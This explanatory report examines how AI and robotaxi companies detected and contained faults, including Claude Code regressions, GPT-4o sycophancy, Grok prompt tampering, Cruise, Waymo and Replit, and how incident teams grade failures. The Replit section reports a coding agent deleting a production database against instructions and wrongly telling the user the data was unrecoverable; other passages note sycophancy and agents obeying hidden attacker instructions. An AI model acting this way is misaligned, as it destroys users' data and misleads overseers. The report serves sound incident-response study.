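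Anthropic had reduced the reasoning deliberately. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and at the high setting some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests found that medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable, so it made medium the default and explained why in the product. Users soon complained, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find and change. Most people kept the default, however, and after more complaints the company reversed the decision. Anthropic knew what it had changed, so it spent most of those 34 days deciding whether the trade-off was acceptable.

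The bug was much harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. To save money, Anthropic also caches recent prompts, storing the processed text so that the next request can reuse it. If a session sits idle, the cache eventually discards its text. Anthropic's engineers decided to have the software delete the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, because the cached copy would be gone anyway and a shorter request would cost less. The software was then supposed to go back to keeping the full history.

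Instead, it deleted the old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped later requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

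The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trials by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so replaying a request in a fresh session would not have revealed it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which accidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

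A fault like this can be hard to detect in the overall failure rate. Suppose 4% of all coding sessions normally fail, and a bug raises the rate to 12% in the 5% of sessions that have been idle. The overall rate rises only to 4.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an operator would have to judge about 31,000 sessions from before the change and as many from after it. An operator who already suspected that idle time mattered could look only at sessions that had been idle, and would need about 140 from each period.

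Anthropic added the word limits to make Opus 4.7 less verbose. The instruction allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction in its next release.

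Small drops like this are easy to miss. Suppose a new prompt reduces the share of tasks a model solves from 70% to 67%. Assuming independent runs and the same 5% risk of a false alarm, a test needs about 3,000 runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces that number, but a 100-task evaluation would still usually miss the drop.

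Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. It said more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public.

### Complaints without one large fault

OpenAI had made a similar promise about staff six months earlier, after complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Reports of poor performance had increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025) writes for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the company's main product figures nor its own use of the agent showed a problem. OpenAI nevertheless announced a full investigation on 24 October, more than five weeks after the launch.

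Engineers improved the feedback command so they could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it. They moved all staff to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off for some users. A small team then spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time.

The team found no large fault that could explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team took it out of service. A bug in how the software restricts the model's choice of tokens made some answers switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The agent also became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to free up space, and it was doing this in more sessions. Other possible causes proved harmless, including two extra newline characters in each request and two months of prompt changes.

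Complaints can come from several small faults at once, or from people using a product in more demanding ways, and then no single repair will end them. Sometimes users dislike the model as designed. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. When the model came out, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already said that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

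### Faults that anyone could see

Grok replies publicly on X, so thousands of people can see a bad answer and compare it with others. Its system prompt caused problems three times in 2025, and users noticed quickly each time.

In February, users found the fault by reading Grok's prompt, which xAI had left open for inspection, so they didn't have to infer it from Grok's answers. Someone had added an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and said that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

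The first sign of the May fault was in Grok's answers, which brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours on Wednesday 14 May, including in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. According to xAI's statement, quoted by Gizmodo, somebody altered the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic.

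xAI explained the incident on Thursday night and said it had reversed the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and promised additional checks. It also published the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The explanation did not settle everything. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same change was behind replies in which Grok questioned the death toll of the Holocaust.

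The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that ran before Grok's own. The update unexpectedly added discarded instructions to the model's input, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes the toxic replies that followed. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X. xAI later removed the old code and restructured the system.

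xAI contained the May and July faults much faster than OpenAI contained sycophancy or Anthropic fixed its bug, but this doesn't show that it monitored its product better. Its accounts credit no internal alarm with finding either fault. The failures were simply much easier to recognise. A working chatbot almost never answers a baseball question with a conspiracy theory, so one such reply is strong evidence of a fault, much like ChatGPT's gibberish in 2024. Flattery and forgetfulness are things a normal chatbot produces every day, so only an increase in them points to a fault. And 16 hours was a long time for a fault that anyone on X could see. Both updates went live at night in California, which may have delayed the response.

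### A fault in 3% of turns

In the second half of 2026, users identified a fault fairly precisely before OpenAI confirmed it. The main accounts are users' posts on OpenAI's forum, so the dates are less certain than those in a company's postmortem.

From about 19 August, ChatGPT subscribers complained that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they had selected, was finishing hard tasks suspiciously quickly and ignoring instructions and files. In the forum thread *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, one user points out that data from ChatGPT's server named a different model, GPT-5.5-mini. *August 26 Update*, a post by another user, relays OpenAI's explanation that a fault had sent about 3% of turns in the Pro and Thinking modes to GPT-5.5-mini. The post dates the repair to 25 August, five or six days after the complaints began.

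Other forum members had offered innocent explanations, saying that outputs naturally vary and that a model asked for its own name may get it wrong. Both are true, but the second did not apply here, because the name came from the server's data rather than the model's answer. OpenAI had also acknowledged a separate rise in errors in Thinking mode on 20 August and marked it as resolved, which could easily have made the whole problem look fixed.

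A 3% fault affects users differently depending on how it is spread. If each turn had an independent 3% chance of going to the wrong model, someone who sent 20 messages a day would encounter the fault on 46% of days, and a retry would reach the right model 97% of the time. If the fault instead affected every turn for 3% of users, those users would have a much worse product and retrying would never help. The overall rate is 3% in both cases, so an operator also has to count failures by user.

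Complaints continued after the repair. On 26 August the same user described tasks that stalled, uploaded files that ChatGPT wrongly reported as missing, and a 25-minute run that produced a report on a 20,000-word story but not the story itself. The user was careful not to attribute these problems to the fault OpenAI had repaired.

Codex had another round of complaints the following month. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the next few days, according to Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*. By 12 September, as Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports, the Codex team had found and dealt with three problems:

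- Some skills, the reusable instructions written for earlier models, were activating too often or preventing the new model from checking its work.
- An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make the agent stop early or reply to old messages. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users.
- Some wrongly configured engines, the servers that run the model, were measurably reducing quality for a small part of the traffic.

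This was much faster than in 2025, when more than five weeks passed before the investigation began. After that investigation, the team decided to create a permanent group to monitor Codex's performance in real use, which may have helped. But one kind of fault from 2025, in which some machines gave worse answers than others, happened again despite the group.

### Would an explicit rule have fired sooner?

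In most of these cases, a simple rule could have flagged the fault earlier, though such a rule is easy to design once the fault is known. The rules that look most useful check the system's configuration, so nobody has to judge its answers.

For Grok, the rule would compare the instructions the model receives with the approved version and raise an alarm at any difference. In May, the alarm would have gone off at about 3:15 a.m., as long as the person who bypassed the review couldn't also turn it off. The comparison has to cover the complete text sent to the model, because the old instructions in the July fault came from other code and a check of the stored prompt might have missed them. The log-probability test from Chauvin and colleagues can also detect a changed prompt, but with hourly readings it takes about a day, too slow for a fault that lasted 16 hours.

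Detecting the August 2026 fault would have required a similar comparison, between the model a user selected and the model that answered. OpenAI's servers evidently recorded which model answered, since users could read it. ChatGPT may sometimes switch models on purpose, so the alarm would have to ignore those switches. Even so, at ChatGPT's scale, a jump of three percentage points in mismatches would be obvious within minutes.

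Claude Code's caching bug caused repeated cache misses, which software could count. One miss was normal after a session had been idle for an hour, but with the bug, the misses continued turn after turn. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions would probably have shown the change on the first day, long before anyone could prove that the answers were worse. It wouldn't have revealed the lost reasoning, but it would have pointed engineers to the right part of the software. Anthropic has since adopted a rule requiring a broad evaluation before every prompt change. That rule would probably have stopped the word-limit instruction before release, since a broader evaluation found the drop that the instruction caused.

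The switch to medium effort needed a different kind of rule, because everyone knew about the change. Anthropic could have decided beforehand how many complaints, over how many days, would make it switch back. Without such a limit, it treated each week of complaints as a reason to redesign the menu.

GPT-4o is the hardest case. A control chart of users' ratings would have shown no problem, or even an improvement. A fixed test could have worked, for example by giving the model bad plans and counting how often it praised them, but OpenAI had no such test in its launch process. With the evidence OpenAI had, the only rule that would have caught the fault is to delay a launch when expert testers object and no existing test covers their objection. That rule would have delayed the update before it affected any users, but it would also delay harmless changes of style that testers dislike. OpenAI had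 made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and it hasn't said how often testers had misgivings about the ones that turned out well, so nobody can tell how many good updates the rule would have delayed.

### Comparing the delays

The companies wrote most of these accounts, and they had reasons to present the events favourably. They decided when a fault counted as recognised, and xAI twice blamed an individual employee. Outsiders can check when Grok's public replies changed, but they have to rely on Anthropic for the date of its caching bug.

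The sample is also selective, which could make the typical delay look shorter or longer than it is. A fault that a company never finds produces no postmortem, so the longest delays are missing. Faults that engineers repair within an hour rarely produce one either, because few people notice them. The delays below come from some prominent cases and can't be used to estimate the typical delay. The table omits Codex's problems because OpenAI's accounts don't give start dates for the individual faults.

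| Fault | Began | First warning | Recognised | Time to containment | Time to full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Expert testers, before launch | 27 April | 3 days | About 5 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Users, soon after the change | Known trade-off | 34 days | 34 days |
| Claude Code, caching bug | 26 March 2026 | Users | By 10 April | 15 days | 15 days |
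| Claude Code, word limits | 16 April 2026 | Broader evaluation, prompted by complaints | By 20 April | 4 days | 4 days |
| Grok, February | Unclear | Users who read the prompt | When users pointed it out | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok, May | 14 May 2025 | Public replies | By 15 May | Less than a day | Less than 2 days |
| Grok, July | 7 July 2025 | Public replies | 8 July | 16 hours | Unclear |
| ChatGPT, wrong model | Unclear | Users, from 19–20 August 2026 | By 25 August | 5–6 days after first complaints | 5–6 days after first complaints |

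## When has a single failure justified a shutdown?

Most of the faults behind those complaints did limited harm in any one conversation, so companies could usually keep their services running while they searched. But a single failure by a driverless car can kill someone, and one by a coding agent can wipe a company's records. The operator of such a system may have to decide whether to shut it down without knowing how often the failure will recur.

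Of three prominent cases, only one led to a full shutdown, and the failure itself was only part of the reason. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), lost its driverless permits in California in October 2023 after one crash, partly because the regulator believed that Cruise had withheld information about it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept operating even though its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Replit, whose coding agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025, kept the agent running and changed what it could access.

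### A robotaxi that drove on after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car steered right and braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. After a collision, the software would either keep the car still or pull it over out of traffic, depending partly on where the car seemed to have been hit. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath. The car travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to California DMV (2023), the state department that licenses driverless cars.

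The software allowed the car to move up to 100 feet, according to Luu, who published detailed notes on the investigation. The car stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the system classified the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor.

Cruise's leaders considered a shutdown the day after the crash, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of the company's conduct, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again after stopping. At a meeting that began at 12:40 p.m., safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a rapid fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data didn't justify grounding it, given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an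 "edge case".

The data on Cruise's cars were thin, with one pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such crashes happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 200 million miles to one per 0.9 million. The chance of a repeat in the next 500,000 miles could therefore have been anywhere from 0.25% to 43%, a range too wide to justify either shutting down or carrying on.

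Cruise spent the next three weeks narrowing it down by searching past driving data and simulating similar crashes. On 26 October it estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of a repeat in 500,000 miles is between 0.5% and 5%. The risk Vogt and West took on 3 October was therefore smaller than it might have been, but they didn't know that at the time.

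### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise briefed several regulators on 3 October. By then, more than 100 of its employees had heard about the dragging. In a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer apparently called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and the team drafted an answer in case the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, asked about it. But in the briefings, staff played a 45-second video and waited for questions. Connection problems disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The company also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior communications staff now knew this was false.

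The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned about the rest from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the whole video, and found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators, and could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw. According to Luu, San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments watched the video without interruptions that day, noticed the dragging and asked about it. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

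On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It cited the technical fault and the failure to disclose it as separate grounds. It wrote that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

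The DMV apparently did not treat the technical fault alone as an emergency, because it received the full video on 13 October and let the cars run for another 11 days. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which implies that a frank briefing would have prevented it. That may understate the car's role, since the DMV's first ground would have applied even if Cruise had been completely open.

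Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. It cited its new risk estimate, the DMV's decision and a wish to improve public trust. In early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Such a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, which is usually fixed with an update. Cruise reported that the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had been running the new software.

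That update was ready within a month of the crash, so the pause that engineers had brought up on 3 October might have lasted about a month. Cruise instead halted all its driving nationwide, including cars with people at the wheel, it later reported. Its chief executive left, and so did nine people whose departures Cruise linked to its poor response.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the company's cars predicted what other road users would do. American drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

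The timeline runs as follows:

- Mid-September: most of the fleet receives the release.
- 22 September: Waymo's monitoring records the first known case.
- 17 October: NHTSA opens an investigation after a news report about a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta.
- 30 October: a Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release.
- 5–17 November: Waymo installs the fix in stages.
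- 10 December: Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix.

NHTSA opened its investigation based on one reported incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA reasoned that with so much driving, "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". Millions of miles without a report were weak evidence against this, because violations go unreported when nobody checks for them.

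NHTSA was right, because by late November bus cameras in the Austin, Texas, school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district about software updates. Some of those five cars may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

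The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on behalf of NHTSA whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request. It believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

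Violations continued, and Austin had documented 23 by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry on 23 January (Education Week, 2026). One had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the August fault could not have prevented this violation, even though the two failures would have looked the same to the children at the bus stop.

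### Did the repair work?

The fix did not end the problem, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it helped. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

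That sounds worse than it is, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost 12 months passed between the fix and the inquiry. If the cars met school buses equally often throughout, about 86% of incidents would come after a fix that changed nothing. Even if the fix prevented three-quarters of later incidents, about 60% of the total would still come after it.

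Waymo's own evidence is also incomplete. The company told reporters that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records and reports the violation. To settle the question, NHTSA needs to know how many school buses Waymo's cars met before and after the fix, and how many they passed illegally.

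### Stopping part of a service

Waymo has restricted its service for other faults. In 2026 it found that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but then drive into the water. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the fleet by 20 April, while a permanent remedy was still in development. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed on 6 May. Waymo also restricted freeway driving when its cars were at risk of entering closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA.

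Both restrictions were possible because Waymo could describe in advance where the danger was. It could do the same for school buses, which run at known times on school days, but it thought it had already fixed that fault, whereas it had no permanent remedy for the other two. That was a reasonable argument against a restriction in November 2025, before anyone could tell whether the fix worked. By late January, when the district reported violations after the recall, the case for a temporary restriction was much stronger.

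Recalls for new faults have continued. Rivers reported on 30 November 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran commands that deleted the app's production database, the live copy of its data, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. He tried a rollback anyway, which restored the data.

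Replit did not withdraw the agent. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on the code could not damage live data. Replit would also add a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything, and make it easier to restore a project from a backup.

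Replit therefore treated the event mainly as a flaw in permissions, which was sensible because retraining the model or rewriting its instructions might have made such a deletion rarer without ruling it out. Replaying Lemkin's session would have been a poor way to decide whether the fault was serious, because in Khurdi's tests on simulated office tasks, models capable of irreversible damage usually did none on a given run. One deletion was enough to prove the important fact, that the agent was able to delete live data.

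### Why one event can be enough

A single failure can prove that a fault exists, though it is little evidence of how often the fault will do harm. This matters most when every copy of a system shares the fault. After a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian, the company's recall report put the share of affected vehicles with the defect at 100%, whereas one human driver dragging a pedestrian doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so. Once engineers have traced a failure to shared software, they can simulate the conditions that trigger it and estimate how often those conditions arise, as Cruise did. They no longer have to infer the fault from a count of failures, as in the Bayesian calculation for unexplained ones.

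A shared fault also becomes more urgent as a fleet grows. Waymo had reached two million miles a week, and at that pace a fault as rare as Cruise's would cause a dangerous collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

The more severe the harm, the less time an operator can wait for better data. A retailer can let 20 customers get a wrong answer about a kettle before it acts, but nobody would wait for a self-driving car to hit 20 pedestrians. Severity reduces the evidence needed for an investigation much more than the evidence needed for a shutdown. Two NHTSA investigations of self-driving cars began after only a few incidents, and neither by itself took a car off the road. The agency began investigating Waymo in January 2026 after one of its cars hit a child near a school in California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, it had opened its inquiry into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians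 after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for stopping, because the operator can't correct a wrong decision later. Operators can prepare for this by making deletions reversible. Lemkin's data survived because a rollback was available, and easier restores should make the next deletion less harmful. If backups are reliable and the agent can't touch them, one deletion is a much weaker reason to shut down the service.

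A regulator that loses confidence in an operator can shut down the whole operation over a limited fault. The operator holds the driving logs, videos and simulation results, so the regulator relies on it for nearly all the evidence that a failure was rare. If the operator leaves out the worst part of one crash, the regulator has to doubt the operator's reports of every other crash. Cruise's estimate of one collision per 10 million to 100 million miles might have reassured the DMV on 3 October. By the time the estimate was ready, the DMV had concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

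### The harm that a shutdown can do

Shutting down an AI system can also harm people if whatever replaces it is more dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, and passengers would otherwise travel the same distance in human-driven cars, a new fault would have to make Waymo's fleet twelve times as dangerous to pedestrians before a shutdown would make them safer.

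A rough comparison with human drivers also favours Vogt and West's decision. Cruise put deaths on American roads at more than 40,000 a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about one death every 80 million miles, and serious injuries are far more common. A fault that risks one serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles may therefore be small compared with the danger from human drivers. The comparison is loose because the fault added to the Cruise cars' other risks, and because city streets differ from the average American road. Even so, it shows how a system that is safer overall than human drivers can still cause a horrifying crash.

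But a short pause gives up only a few weeks of that benefit, and a partial one gives up even less. Waymo could have stopped driving in Austin for a few hours on school days and kept nearly all its service. For those hours, the fleet's average safety matters less than how often its cars pass stopped school buses compared with human drivers, who set a low standard. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass stopped buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no rate for people or for Waymo's cars.

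## How do incident teams grade a failure and choose a response?

At a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise's leaders had to decide whether to ground their cars. Incident teams try to settle as much of this kind of decision as they can in advance by agreeing how to grade a failure, who takes charge, and what that person may do before anyone knows the cause.

### The incident-response cycle

Most of these procedures come from computer security. The standard American guide is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, whose 2012 edition described four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, rewrote the guide around six functions:

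- Govern: set the policy and decide who has authority.
- Identify: learn which systems and risks the organisation has.
- Protect: put safeguards in place, such as tested backups.
- Detect: find and analyse possible incidents.
- Respond: contain the incident and look for its cause.
- Recover: restore the service and confirm that it works.

The first three go on all the time, and the last three deal with a particular incident. Staff pass on lessons as they learn them instead of saving them for a final review. In 2012 a team usually finished with an incident in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

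The guide fits AI systems only in part. It defines an incident, roughly, as an unlawful threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or a breach of law or security policy. An attacker who plants false text in a retailer's returns policy causes such an incident, but an assistant that gives a customer the same wrong answer by misreading a correct policy usually doesn't. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) therefore separates attacks on AI systems from harm through misuse or malfunction, such as hallucination or sycophancy. NIST plans guidance for each. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work.

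Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) says operators often can't see why an AI system acted as it did, so they can't tell how far a fault reaches and may suspend far more than necessary. Industry guidance mostly addresses attacks. *Defending AI Systems*, from the technology company coalition CoSAI, keeps the NIST cycle and adds an inventory of AI systems and specialised response teams, but its examples are threats such as poisoned documents and model theft.

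In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers agents that misbehave without an attacker. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. This would include Replit's agent deleting Jason Lemkin's database, but not an agent obeying an attacker's hidden instruction, because somebody did instruct it. The agencies also want organisations to track near misses, rehearse their response, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. They recommend severity scores, but list the scores themselves as future work.

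### A severity table for a support agent

Nelson and colleagues advise teams to rank incidents rather than handle them in the order they arrive. They suggest considering factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations and data, and how easily the organisation can recover. Teams express that ranking as a severity level, which determines who responds and how soon.

No standard table exists for AI customer service, but the retailer from the earlier examples could use one like this:

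| Level | What happened | Who takes charge | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A wrong answer that costs the customer little, with no sign of a pattern | Nobody yet | Log it for the weekly review |
| 3 | Repeated wrong answers on one topic, which staff can put right | On-call engineer, the same day | Send that topic to staff |
| 2 | Wrong actions that staff can reverse, such as mistaken refunds, or wrong answers on many topics | Incident lead, within 30 minutes | Require human approval or roll back |
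| 1 | Harm that staff can't reverse, such as a leak of personal data or dangerous advice | Incident lead, within 5 minutes | Disable the feature or withdraw the agent |

The team grades a failure by the worst harm its cause could plausibly do before the next review. If the team can't choose between two levels, it starts with the more serious one and regrades when it knows more.

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant wrongly refused to accept a kettle for return. A single wrong answer like this is Level 4. An engineer replays the question 20 times and the assistant gets it wrong every time, so the failure moves to Level 3. The engineer sends all questions about that kettle to staff, finds the corrupted returns policy, and searches the logs for customers who received the same answer. The assistant gets six such questions a day, so staff can contact everyone affected. If the assistant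 had told people that a kettle recalled as a fire risk was safe to use, the failure would be Level 1 from the start, even at six questions a day.

Now suppose a customer asks about an order and sees a stranger's name and address. The retailer has only one report, but nobody can undo the disclosure and the cause may affect every customer, so this is Level 1. A rule to escalate after a single failure of a named kind is called a one-event trigger. Within minutes the lead disables order lookup, but the assistant keeps answering general questions. Engineers search the logs for other lookups in which the customer and the order didn't match. After two hours they find that an employee had merged two accounts by mistake and that nobody else was affected. The lead separates the accounts, restores the feature and lowers the grade. If customers make 3,000 lookups a day, about 250 went to staff while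 the feature was off.

Nelson and colleagues suggest naming a lead for each incident, whom many companies call the incident commander. The lead decides what to do and keeps track of who is doing what, so the engineers can investigate. NIST uses "escalation" for adding resources or changing time frames and "elevation" for bringing in more senior managers, so two teams that promise to escalate may mean different things.

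### Containment before diagnosis

Incident teams generally contain a failure before they look for its cause, because diagnosis can be slow. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Anthropic, for instance, needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of its caching bug. In-Q-Tel recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system while the cause is unknown and who decides.

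The lead still has to know roughly where the fault is. Sending kettle questions to staff works only if the fault is confined to kettles. Containment can also destroy evidence, since a rollback may remove the only running copy of the version that failed. Engineers should save the logs, prompt and settings before containing the fault, which takes minutes if the system already records them.

Security teams sometimes deliberately delay containment to watch an attacker. Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay is dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems. They also suggest that teams consider how long each containment measure should last. Teams might have to remove one workaround within hours and another within two weeks. An emergency restriction with no end date can easily become permanent.

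### Error budgets and burn rates

Severity levels rank failures mainly by harm. Many software teams use an error budget to decide when frequent small failures need attention. If a retailer promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days, the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. At 10,000 requests a day, the budget allows 300 failed requests over the 30 days.

The burn rate is the observed error rate divided by the allowed one, and

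share of budget used = burn rate × length of window / length of budget period

Thirty days have 720 hours. If requests fail at 14.4 times the allowed rate for one hour, they use 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget. For the retailer, that means six failures among about 417 requests. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (an SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as the 99.9% above) recommends three starting points:

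| Budget used | Window | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Call an engineer at once |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Call an engineer at once |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket for working hours |

Alerts come sooner when a larger share of requests fails. If the service had no earlier errors, the one-hour rule fires after about 52 seconds when every request fails and after about 17 minutes when 5% fail. An error rate of 0.2% never triggers either of the first two rules, but it opens a ticket after 36 hours.

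Simpler rules send too many alerts or send them too late. A team that raises an alert whenever errors exceed 0.1% over ten minutes could receive 144 alerts a day and still meet its target. If it waits until errors have stayed high for an hour, a total outage will use 140% of the month's error budget before the alert goes off. Google also adds a second, shorter window, such as five minutes alongside the hour, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

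Burn rates work well for failed requests because the server records every failure immediately, but it logs a fluent wrong answer as a success. The retailer could apply its 0.5% limit on wrong answers to the answers staff have checked, but 100 checks a day is only about four an hour. One wrong answer among four is 25%, or 50 times the allowed rate, so every mistake staff found would trigger a call to an engineer. Three-day windows help, but not enough. If the true error rate is a normal 0.3%, the error rate among the 300 answers checked in three days will still exceed the limit about 23% of the time.

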